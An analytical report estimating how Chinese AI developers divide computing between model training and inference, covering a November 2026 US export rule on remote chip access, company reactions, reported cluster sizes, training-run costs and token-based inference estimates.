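ChinaTalk says that latency, the delay in sending data over a distance, probably prevents Chinese companies from using the foreign capacity for large-scale training. A reader objected that latency doesn't prevent training and isn't even the main obstacle to most inference, and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad matter more.

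Latency would probably make it hard for a company to combine a cluster in Johor with one in Beijing for a single training run. But if all the chips are in Johor, the engineers can be anywhere. They send the training data once and fetch the weights at the end. Twenty trillion tokens of text take up about 80 terabytes, which an ordinary commercial link of 10 gigabits a second could carry in about 18 hours.

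Data rules are a more serious obstacle, though they affect some kinds of training more than others. Pre-training relies heavily on public text and code, which are easier to send abroad than private conversations. Post-training may use records of how people in China used an earlier model, and a company might have to do that work in China. The same rules make it awkward to answer Chinese users' questions from data centers in Malaysia. They probably discourage serving Chinese users from abroad more than pre-training there.

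### The rule of November 2026

The US government moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's terms.

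Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country now needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The requirement also applies if an owner first uses the chips for other customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the limit.

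The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. An owner can't avoid it by splitting chips across several buildings, because the rule counts data centers that share work over a network together.

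A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny compared with the reported Tencent contract, which would exceed the limit more than a hundredfold even if its chips were no faster than H100s. But the cluster is still enough for some model development. At 25% of peak speed, it would take about six months to complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the size in the earlier worked example. It could easily handle experiments and small models.

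Data centers that already provided more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to any operator that hopes to buy more American chips. Companies can submit comments on the rule until January 19, and Morrison Foerster says some of its claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable. Many existing rentals may therefore still be running.

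A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. Qualifying American companies are exempt. Oracle could presumably keep expanding in Johor for American customers, but it would need a license for chips meant for ByteDance or Tencent.

### What the companies' reactions suggest

If Chinese companies had rented foreign chips only to serve foreign users, losing the chips would hurt overseas services but have little effect on the development of new models. The companies' comments on the rule are therefore some evidence of how they used the chips, and Tencent's fit the training explanation best.

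Tencent reported its results on November 18, days after the rule came out. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the cloud business was unaffected because it was "primarily running inference", which he said could run on surprisingly few Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Martin Lau, the president, said the next Hy model would take longer to train.

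Mitchell's remark is also unusually direct evidence about the split, since Tencent doesn't publish how its cloud customers use their computing. But "primarily" could mean 55% or 95%, and the remark doesn't cover the computing Tencent uses for its own models.

Lau's remark shows that Tencent trains on chips the restrictions affect, but not where those chips are. According to 东方财富网, Tencent's managers said the restrictions reduce the computing available to the company whether it rents capacity or builds its own. Some of the expected delay may come from chips Tencent can no longer import into China, now that Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales there.

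The company had reasons to present things this way. Investors want to hear that cloud revenue is safe, and the Chinese government wants companies to rely on domestic chips. Blaming US policy for a late model is also more comfortable than blaming its own researchers, and Lau added that the restrictions set back everyone in China. Even so, a company spending record sums to catch up in AI gains little by telling shareholders that its next model will be late, so Lau's admission deserves more weight than Mitchell's reassurance.

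Tencent released a major version of Hy about every two months in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). A gap of six months before the next one would support Lau's prediction, though a more ambitious model could also cause a gap that long. Lau also said that Tencent has been making its training and inference more efficient every year, 钛媒体 reports. Those gains could offset part of the loss.

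Alibaba's reaction was almost the opposite of Tencent's. The rule is one reason for Eddie Wu's lower forecast for cloud growth next year, but he told analysts it was too early to say how it would affect the Qwen models. He expects cloud growth to return to 50% or more by 2028. His comments may mean that Alibaba used much of its restricted capacity for cloud customers and less for Qwen. But those customers include AI labs that train models, so lower cloud growth could still mean less training.

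Alibaba may lower its long-term computing target of 20 gigawatts of data centers. Sean (2026), in the newsletter article *Alibaba Cloud*, links the possible cut to the new rule and to the wait for Alibaba's own chips. The target is weak evidence of the split between training and other uses, since it counts power for every purpose. 饶 reports that Wu was talking about plans both in China and abroad, so the possible cut also doesn't show how much of the capacity was to be overseas.

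Wu has a reason to sound calm about Qwen. Alibaba plans to list its chip designer, T-Head, in Hong Kong, and buyers of those shares will want to believe that T-Head's chips can train the largest models. Wu said that they already can, but that production would not increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. Wu said Alibaba would then have more control over how fast it develops new models, which suggests that it has less control until then.

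Moonshot's reported expectations are the closest thing to an estimate of how much training happens abroad. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the usual six months between Moonshot's major releases could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. If the pace of releases depended only on the amount of computing, doubling the interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's development computing is abroad. The share would be higher if Moonshot could replace some of the lost computing with Chinese chips. It could be lower if Moonshot has plenty of computing at home and does only its final training runs abroad, because a smaller loss could then cause the same delay.

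The sources are anonymous, and their motives are unknown. People close to Moonshot might want to prepare investors for delays or persuade US officials that the rule harms American cloud companies. Supporters of the rule could cite the prediction as proof that it works.

Lost computing may not be the only cause of delays. According to the same report, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. One source attributed part of the holdup to American developers' growing success at stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The source added that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. If so, Z.ai was counting on chips covered by the rule to finish a frontier model, but the effect of the restrictions is already hard to separate from that of the barriers to distillation.

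Rental prices are an early, independent sign of how much computing Chinese companies were renting. The hourly price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, and data centers in Asia were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones. The search for new tenants suggests that Chinese demand was large enough for data centers to notice its loss. The price drop is too small and too recent to show how large that demand was, and many Chinese tenants may not have to leave before February.

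## Cluster sizes and published training runs

A developer needs thousands of linked chips to pre-train a large model in a reasonable time, but it can serve the finished model from much smaller groups. The size of a company's biggest cluster therefore limits how large a training run it could have completed. Published accounts of training runs show how much of their cluster capacity developers have used at once.

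### Why pre-training needs many linked chips

Chips pre-training a model must combine their results each time the software adjusts the weights. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, so the weights were adjusted at least about 350,000 times. One slow machine can delay all the others at each adjustment, and chips with slow connections would spend much of the run waiting.

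Background tasks that compete with training for the host machines' CPUs cause greater delays in larger clusters. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that when engineers at China Telecom stopped this competition, training became 1–2% faster on 512 accelerators and 5–10% faster on 8,192.

Breakdowns are frequent too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 175 incidents, including planned restarts to change the code, during a three-month job on 9,600 Nvidia GPUs. A more complicated one-month job had 125, or about four a day. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready and removes suspect ones in groups, because finding the exact fault would leave thousands of chips idle longer. With these methods, the jobs made progress up to 97% of the time.

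Inference needs far fewer chips per copy of a model. China Telecom pre-trained a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, but its engineers simulated serving the same model on only 32. At that rate, the training chips could run 256 copies. Each copy could be in a different city, and a breakdown in one would not affect the others. (The engineers warn that the simulation may make serving look more efficient than it is in practice.)

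Post-training can also use fairly small groups of chips. According to Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Training Quick Start*, fine-tuning a 300-billion-parameter model takes at least 112 of Baidu's Kunlun P800 chips, or 16 with a less demanding method. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, the team used 1,000 Ascend chips. A company without a large cluster could therefore still be doing a lot of model development.

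### What cluster size can rule out

The largest run a cluster can complete depends on three numbers:

*Largest run = number of chips × operations per chip-hour × hours*

A training run has a practical maximum length, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can still finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months are not worthwhile, with a 90% range of 6 to 14 months. In 8.6 months, 9,600 H800s working at 25% of their peak speed could perform about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A company with only those chips could not plausibly have trained a model that needed ten times as many operations.

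But the owner may never use the whole cluster for one training run. When Baidu switched on 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips in April 2025, its chief executive, Robin Li, said they could train a model like DeepSeek's or let a thousand customers fine-tune smaller models at the same time, according to Samaa TV's *China's Baidu says its Kunlun chip cluster can train DeepSeek-like models*. That would be true even if Baidu planned to use the cluster only for customers' small jobs.

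The limit isn't absolute either, because a developer can spread one run over several clusters, as Epoch AI notes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a simulator that estimates the cost and efficiency of training on various kinds of hardware, including groups of 16 H100e or fewer. Slow connections make such runs harder, but a list of large clusters could miss them.

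### The largest reported clusters and jobs

Reported cluster sizes can refer to chips a company plans to buy, chips it has installed, or chips that worked together on one job.

| Company | Chips | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs | One job |
| China Telecom | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C | One job, on part of a larger cluster |
| Baidu | 5,000 Kunlun P800 | Cluster that trained one model |
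| Baidu | 30,000 Kunlun P800 | Installed by April 2025 |
| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese chips | Cluster for training and inference |
| Sugon | more than 100,000 Chinese chips | Number the system can support |
| JD Cloud | 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs | Planned in September 2026 |

ByteDance provides the most detail about individual jobs. It used its 9,600 GPUs for three months to pre-train a model with more than 70 billion weights, and for one month to pre-train another with more than 200 billion. The second model took less time partly because it uses only some of its weights for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The company doesn't say which products these models became.

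The paper mentions 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance was already training at about this scale a year earlier, when *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) described its system for using more than 10,000 GPUs. Its biggest runs may still have grown in between, since companies often publish such papers long after the work and choose which jobs to describe.

ByteDance's platform has more than 200,000 GPUs, according to one version of the 2025 paper's abstract, but another version omits the number. If that number is right, each of the two detailed jobs used less than 5% of the platform's GPUs. The 19 large jobs together could have used a larger share. If they all ran within one year on 9,600 GPUs each, they would have used about 130 million GPU-hours if each lasted a month, or 400 million if each lasted three. A platform with 200,000 GPUs would provide 1.75 billion GPU-hours in a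 year, so the large jobs would account for between 7% and 23% of that total.

That range is only a rough guide, because the paper doesn't give the length of most of these jobs or the period they cover. Some may have been experiments or failed runs, and the platform probably contains several kinds of chips. ByteDance tested its recovery software on 16,384 L20s, a much weaker Nvidia chip, so even a very large job can be a software test.

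Most of ByteDance's training jobs must be far smaller than the three-month run, which used 21 million GPU-hours. The company recorded 778,135 training jobs in three months. Even if all 200,000 GPUs had run nothing else, the average job would have used only about 560 GPU-hours. The small jobs are probably mostly experiments and tests.

Baidu's 30,000-chip cluster was much larger than the training job it later described. In November 2025, seven months after Li's announcement, the company said that a 5,000-card cluster had trained a multimodal model, one that handles images or sound as well as text. In the same speech, the head of its cloud business said P800s handled the vast majority of Baidu's inference (Yicai Global, *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*). Because Baidu uses the same type of chip for training and inference, the 30,000 chips can't all be counted as training capacity.

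A Baidu manager also described a 32,000-card cluster in August 2025, according to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *How Baidu Built a 32,000‑Card AI Super‑Compute Cluster*. This may be an enlarged version of the April cluster or a separate one for a customer, so adding the two could count some chips twice. According to Coinlive, Baidu said in 2026 that it had trained an important version of Ernie 5.1 on an all-Kunlun cluster and had delivered several 10,000-card clusters. Coinlive doesn't give the number of cards used to train Ernie.

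The largest cluster linked to a particular Chinese model belongs to Meituan, a food-delivery company. Meituan described its LongCat-2.0 as the first model with over a trillion weights to be both trained and run on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that the company trained the model on 50,000 chips. Under the first wording, Meituan could, for example, have used 30,000 chips for training and 20,000 for serving, or all 50,000 for each in turn.

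If all 50,000 chips worked on the training run, it was much larger than the runs Huawei had made public by mid-2025, which used only several thousand chips each. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reports that more labs are now trying Chinese chips for the early stages of training. Meituan's cluster would still make up only about 1% of the 4.8 million chips that ChinaTalk counted in China.

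The announced clusters of 100,000 chips are weaker evidence of training, because their chips may not all be used for one model. JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan to use theirs for training, inference and robotics, and to rent out capacity, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). The supercomputer maker Sugon has shown hardware for a system that can also do scientific calculations. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware*, report that universities, companies and individuals will be able to use it.

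### What recent runs cost

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is still a useful reference point because its developer published the total GPU-hours for the final training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the total as 2.788 million H800-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.6 million, the widely reported cost of the model. *LLMs4All* (2025) says the training used 2,048 H800s for 55 days, or about 2.7 million GPU-hours, which is close to the published total.

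DeepSeek's number is plausible, though some people have doubted it. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight for each token, the run required 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek's number is right, each H800 ran at about 33% of its peak 16-bit speed, which is within the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, which makes this speed easier to reach.

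DeepSeek's account of V4's pre-training gives the size of the models and the amount of data, but not the chip-hours or the cost. An outsider can estimate both by assuming that DeepSeek got as much computation from each chip-hour as it did with V3. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, so pre-training it took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 8.2 million H800-hours at V3's rate. The same method works for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has almost the same design. ByteDance's two jobs are easier to cost because the company published the number of chips and the approximate duration.

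| Run | Basis | GPU-hours (million) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, full run | Published hours | 2.8 | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pre-training | Size and tokens | about 2.1 | about $4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training | Size and tokens | about 8.2 | about $16 million |
| LongCat-2.0, pre-training | Size and tokens | about 8.5 | about $17 million |
| ByteDance, one-month job | Chips and duration | about 6.9 | about $14 million |
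| ByteDance, three-month job | Chips and duration | about 21 | about $42 million |

The real cost of LongCat-2.0 was probably higher. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", or at least 48 million chip-hours, more than five times the estimate in the table. Unless Meituan also counted experiments or unsuccessful runs, the Chinese chips must have done far less work per hour than DeepSeek's H800s did. Slower chips should cost less to rent, but probably not by enough to offset the extra hours.

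The estimates for V4 are also too low because they leave out post-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and used reinforcement learning to improve each one. It then trained a single model to combine the specialists' abilities. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so post-training could have added a lot to the cost.

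All of these runs are small by American standards. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips, H100s, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. That model came out in 2024, so the gap with current American runs is probably larger. For most recent Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Seed models, outsiders also have to estimate costs from model size and training data.

### DeepSeek's training and serving in early 2025

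DeepSeek is a rare case where training and serving can be compared directly, because it used H800 GPUs both to train V3 and to serve V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from V3. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), it served users from an average of 226.75 machines with eight GPUs each over the 24 hours from midday on February 27, 2025, which comes to about 43,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, serving users for 64 days would have taken about as much computing as V3's final training run.

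The final run was only part of the work that went into V3, so its size alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek used more compute for R&D or for inference. If final runs accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, its R&D took between 12 million and 29 million GPU-hours. A full year of serving at February's rate would take about 16 million.

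| What counts as model development | GPU-hours (million) | Days of serving to equal it | Development's share with a year of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | 2.8 | 64 | 15% |
| All R&D, if final runs are 22.6% of it | 12.3 | 283 | 44% |
| All R&D, if final runs are 9.6% of it | 29.0 | 667 | 65% |

Inference takes up most of the computing in the first two rows, and model development takes up most of it in the third. DeepSeek hasn't published its total R&D compute, so its figures don't show which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. Also, the other companies' shares are based on spending, and DeepSeek may experiment more or less than they do.

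The serving figure is just as uncertain over a full year. It comes from a single day about two months after V3's release, when DeepSeek was suddenly very popular, and usage could have risen or fallen later. The figure also leaves out inference at other companies that host DeepSeek's models. Adding R1's training and other final runs from the same period would increase the estimate of R&D compute.

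DeepSeek also had spare capacity on its serving machines. The number in use peaked at 278, about 51 more than the average. If all 278 were available around the clock, about 9,800 GPU-hours a day were free for research and training, mostly at night. Over a year, that would be 3.6 million GPU-hours, more than V3's final run used. A large pre-training run would be hard to fit into these gaps, but rollouts and small experiments would fit well. Classifying all 278 machines as inference hardware would miss this work.

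### One training run and a quarter's capex

At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, pre-training V4-Pro would have cost roughly 110 million yuan. Alibaba's capex in the September quarter was 50.5 billion yuan, more than 450 times as much. Alibaba didn't train V4-Pro, but the comparison is good evidence that final runs at the published scale can account for only a small share of a hyperscaler's capital spending.

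The comparison is much weaker evidence about frontier development as a whole. It compares a few months' rent with the full price of machines that will work for years. To pre-train V4-Pro in 90 days, a company would need about 3,800 H800s. At the H100's original price of $44,000 each, they would cost about 1.1 billion yuan, ten times the estimated cost of the run. Buying chips for this run would therefore cost the equivalent of 2.2% of Alibaba's quarterly capex, compared with 0.2% for renting them. After the run, the company could use the chips for several more years of training or inference.

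The developer also has to pay for the experiments behind the run. If the run's 110 million yuan was 9.6% to 22.6% of the spending on R&D compute for the model, the total was about 0.5 billion to 1.1 billion yuan, which would be 1% to 2.3% of Alibaba's capex for the quarter. A hyperscaler with several model families would spend more, as would one that generated large amounts of synthetic data.

Chinese developers may also train smaller models than they would like because they lack chips. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power was the main constraint, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). If more chips become available, MiniMax could spend much more on its next run without changing its priorities.

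ByteDance plans to train on a larger scale. According to Yicai Global, its Seed team will put more effort into pre-training and has decided against distillation, which a senior member called the easiest way to produce a highly capable model within months. Seed thinks leading foreign labs train on about 200 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens with four times as many weights per token as V4-Pro would take about 24 times as much computing as V4-Pro's training did. At the same cost per operation, the run would cost around 2.7 billion yuan, about 5% of Alibaba's capex in the September quarter. A company that bought a new cluster for the run would have to spend several times that amount up front.

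## Estimates of inference from usage

Published training runs show roughly how much computing a final run takes. For inference, outsiders can estimate the number of chips needed from the number of tokens a company's models process each day. Tencent and the Chinese government have released token counts large enough to suggest that serving users takes up a big part of China's AI hardware, but the chip estimates depend heavily on a few assumptions.

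### From tokens to chips

To process one token, a model does about two operations for each of its active weights, the ones it uses for that token. The number of chips needed is then:

*Chips = tokens per second × 2 × active weights ÷ (peak speed × utilization)*

智东西 reports that WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, had more than 10 million daily users in early November 2026 and processed over 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.16 billion a second. If the models behind it have 20 billion active weights on average, they would perform about 46 million trillion operations a second. If each H100 ran at 10% of its peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, WorkBuddy would need about 470,000 H100e.

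The assumed 20 billion weights per token is between the figures for Tencent's own models. Hy4 preview uses 49 billion of its 770 billion weights for each token, according to Tencent (2026), and the full Hy4 is the same size. Hy4 flash uses only 12 billion, but Tencent released it in mid-November, after WorkBuddy had reached 100 trillion tokens a day. If WorkBuddy ran mainly on Tencent's largest model at the time, 49 billion would be a better assumption.

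Active weights are also an imperfect guide to cost. In Tencent's internal tests, Hy4 flash completed a task for a thirteenth of what Hy4 preview cost, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026), although it has about a quarter as many active weights. The full Hy4 cost about 50% more than the preview, despite being the same size. This may be partly because the models need different numbers of tokens for a task.

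The 10% utilization allows for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory while generating text, and for the spare capacity operators keep for busy hours. Using the faster 8-bit format for the arithmetic could halve the total. But the formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier text, which grows with conversation length and can be considerable for agents.

### Why agents reread so much text

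WorkBuddy's figures come to about 10 million tokens per user per day, roughly the length of 75 novels. People don't type or read nearly that much, so most of it must be text that the agent processes repeatedly.

An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, searching it, editing a line and running a test, and calls the model again after each one. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent sends the whole history each time: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the files it has opened and the results so far.

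Suppose an AI agent starts a job with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 more. Over 100 steps, the agent sends the model about 7 million tokens, but only 119,000 of them are new. The other 98% are repeats. In a 20-step job, about 93% of the tokens are repeats.

Servers avoid most of the repeated work by caching, which means saving the results of processing earlier text and loading them at the next step. If WorkBuddy's servers can load saved results for 90% of its tokens with almost no computation, the estimate falls from 470,000 H100e to 47,000. The table shows how much the other assumptions affect the estimate.

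| Assumptions | H100e with no reuse | H100e with 90% reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion active weights, 10% of peak speed | 470,000 | 47,000 |
| 12 billion active weights, 10% | 280,000 | 28,000 |
| 49 billion active weights, 10% | 1,150,000 | 115,000 |
| 20 billion active weights, 5% | 940,000 | 94,000 |
| 20 billion active weights, 20% | 230,000 | 23,000 |
| 12 billion active weights, 20% | 140,000 | 14,000 |
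| 49 billion active weights, 5% | 2,290,000 | 229,000 |

The highest estimate exceeds the total number of AI chips that ChinaTalk counted in China, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. The estimate of 470,000 chips also looks too high. At $2 per chip-hour, that many chips would cost about 14 billion yuan a quarter, nearly the full amount by which Tencent's new AI products reduced its third-quarter profit. With 90% reuse, the cost would be about 1.4 billion yuan, which leaves room in that amount for training Hy, running the other apps and advertising them.

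Cached tokens still use some computing capacity, because servers have to store the saved results and read them back. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged 4 yuan per million tokens of new input to its R1 model and 1 yuan for cached input, according to the research firm IDC's 2025 report on Chinese AI computing. If a cached token also used a quarter as much capacity as a new one, WorkBuddy would need about 150,000 H100e even with 90% reuse. The real fraction is probably smaller, since a developer doesn't have to pass on all of its savings to customers.

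Tencent hasn't said what share of WorkBuddy's tokens its servers reuse. Raising the assumed share from 80% to 95% would cut the estimate from 94,000 H100e to 23,000, as large a change as switching from Tencent's largest Hy4 model to its smallest.

### Token counts for the whole country

China processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to the National Data Administration, the country's main data regulator. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reports these figures without breaking them down into new text, cached text and generated output. It also gives no breakdown by paying customers, free users and developers' own work, such as generating training data. If the count includes developers' work, some of the tokens belong under R&D.

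A 1,400-fold increase in just over two years means that usage doubled about every two and a half months. The number of chips grew far more slowly. IDC estimated that China's AI computing capacity would be about two and a half times as large in 2025 as in 2023. Usage could grow faster than hardware partly because it started from almost nothing. Under the first set of assumptions for WorkBuddy, and with no caching, 100 billion tokens a day would have needed only about 470 H100e. Computing per token also fell, because models became more efficient and agents resend much of the same text, which can be cached. Token growth therefore greatly overstates growth in the computing used for inference.

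The official count, from March, is out of date. By November, WorkBuddy alone was handling over 70% as many tokens as the whole country had in March, if Tencent and the government count tokens the same way. Hy4 flash passed 50 trillion tokens on its first day, although some of those may also be included in WorkBuddy's total.

Tencent believes WorkBuddy's users consume more tokens a day than those of any other AI app in China. The ranking covers only apps, so it excludes tokens that ByteDance's and Alibaba's cloud customers use through the Doubao and Qwen models. If Tencent is right, the Doubao app processes fewer tokens than WorkBuddy despite having many more users (100 million a day during the Chinese New Year holiday in February). The number of users is evidently a poor guide to an app's computing needs when some ask short questions and others run agents for hours.

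IDC forecasts that companies selling access to hosted models in China will process 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026, about 110 trillion a day, and earn about 18.6 billion yuan from them, according to BizTechReports' *China is leading the AI supercycle and the distance is growing* (2026). The average price would be about 0.47 yuan per million tokens, less than half what DeepSeek charged for cached input to R1 in early 2025. This low price is consistent with most tokens being cached or coming from small models, though competition has also pushed prices down.

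### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk has published the most detailed estimate of how China's chips are used. Corvino estimated how much computing each use requires, then added chips that are idle or not yet installed. The inference estimates are given as the number of H100 equivalents (H100e) running continuously.

| Use | H100e | Share of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses' software calling models directly | 50,000 | 21% |
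| Surveillance, military-related AI, industrial systems and unknown uses | 45,000 | 19% |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 13% |
| Casual chatbot users | about 1,000 | under 1% |
| All other inference | about 111,000 | 47% |
| Total | 237,000 | 100% |

The last group is what remains after subtracting the others. It includes 175–240 million regular users of AI, users abroad whose requests run on Chinese servers, video generators such as Kling and Seedance, and scientific computing. Corvino allocated a third more to scientific computing than to domestic video generation.

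The estimate for Chinese businesses starts from American usage. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organizations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Corvino counted each organization at the minimum for its group, which gives 290 trillion tokens a year, and assumed that an H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. On those figures, OpenAI's business customers would need at least 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added rough guesses for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. The resulting estimate for Chinese businesses ranges from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e.

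Corvino is least sure of the surveillance and military category. China has 600–700 million cameras, and matching people across them could require data-center chips even if the cameras do the first stage of processing. There is almost no public record of military use. Recommendation systems rank videos and products around the clock, but often on specialized chips that are hard to compare with an H100.

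To estimate training compute, Corvino multiplied the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek published for V3 by 1.5 because, in Corvino's view, Chinese labs have reasons to understate their computing. The estimate covers several frontier runs a year at each of five large developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), with extra for experiments and failed runs. It also includes ten mid-sized labs, five state or military-related developers, video and image models, and simulations for self-driving cars. It allots about 50 million hours to research outside the runs. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year.

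Corvino assumed that training clusters run for four months of the year and are in use 80% of that time, which gives 2,336 useful hours per chip. Dividing 298 million H100e-hours by 2,336 gives about 128,000 H100e for training. For inference, Corvino assumed that deployed chips are in use 55% of the time, so doing the work of 237,000 H100e running continuously would require about 431,000.

Training therefore accounts for 23% of the roughly 558,000 H100e that this estimate assigns to a use. It accounts for 13% of the chip-hours used, because the training chips are idle for most of the year while the inference chips are busy more than half the time. The 23% is closer to training's share of capital spending if the training chips are in fact idle between runs, but the 13% is closer if their owners use them for inference between runs, as Corvino says can happen.

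Both shares are probably too low, because the estimate for training is too small. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $470 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. At $2 an hour, that would pay for about 240 million chip-hours, or four-fifths of what Corvino estimated for the whole country in a year. ByteDance's large training jobs alone could have used 130 million to 400 million chip-hours if they all ran within a year. If training were three times the estimate and inference were unchanged, training would account for about 30% of chip-hours used.

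To estimate China's total stock, Corvino assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 H100e by 20% gives 2.8 million. The estimate falls to 1.9 million if the share is 30% and rises to 5.6 million if it is 10%.

This step counts some idleness twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests and between training runs. On average, inference keeps 237,000 busy and training about 34,000. If those 271,000 are 20% of the total, China has about 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's estimate. Corvino's estimate nearly matches ChinaTalk's count of chips, but because of the double counting, the match is weak support for either number or for the split between uses.

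Corvino estimated that if inference grows twofold, fivefold or tenfold by the end of 2026 and training stays unchanged, training would have 13%, 6% or 3% of the chips assigned to a use. These shares depend on the assumption of constant training, but developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai have increased their R&D spending as usage has grown.

### Why 140 trillion tokens seem to need 7.3 million chips

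A reader commenting at ChinaTalk asked how the estimate fits with the official count of 140 trillion tokens a day, which by the reader's calculation would imply 7.3 million H100e. Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour gives the same number. That is four times the stock of chips ChinaTalk counted inside China and about 31 times the 237,000 Corvino assigned to inference.

Corvino's rate for businesses is almost certainly too low for this purpose, since the figures for casual users imply a much higher one. About 300 million people using 1,000 tokens each a day would consume 300 billion tokens a day. If 1,000 H100e can handle that, each processes 12.5 million tokens an hour, nearly 16 times the rate for businesses.

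DeepSeek's overview of its serving system provides measurements. Over 24 hours in February 2025, the company used about 43,500 GPU-hours to process 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from cache, and generate 168 billion output tokens. That is 17.8 million tokens per GPU-hour, or 10 million excluding the cached ones.

| Basis | Tokens per chip-hour | H100e for 140 trillion tokens a day |
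|---|---|---|
| Corvino's rate for businesses | 0.8 million | 7.3 million |
| 20 billion active weights, 10% of peak speed, no reuse | 8.9 million | 655,000 |
| Corvino's figures for casual users | 12.5 million | 467,000 |
| DeepSeek's servers, February 2025 | 17.8 million | 328,000 |
| 20 billion active weights, 10% of peak speed, 90% reuse | 89 million | 66,000 |

The number of tokens per chip-hour accounts for most of the gap. Using DeepSeek's rate instead of Corvino's lowers the estimate 22-fold. A rate of 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour might suit a large model generating long answers, but the tokens counted for businesses and agents are probably mostly input, which chips process much faster. DeepSeek is unusually efficient, so other companies may need more chips than its rate suggests, though those serving mostly agents may need fewer because they can reuse more text.

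Corvino also seems to have assumed too few tokens. At 0.8 million tokens an hour each, 237,000 H100e would process only about 4.5 trillion a day, 3% of the official count, even if they did nothing else. Assuming too few tokens and too many chips per token may have produced roughly the right total, because the two errors offset each other. A few hundred thousand H100e for language-model inference in March 2026 is plausible, but mainly because of DeepSeek's measurement rather than Corvino's estimate.

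### What IDC's forecast measures

Articles about Chinese AI often cite IDC for the claim that inference's share will grow from 41.3% in 2023 to 73% in 2028. The two figures come from different editions of the report on Chinese AI computing that IDC produces with the server maker Inspur. The 41.3% figure is in the *2023-2024年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告*, written in late 2023, and the 73% figure is in the 2025 edition.

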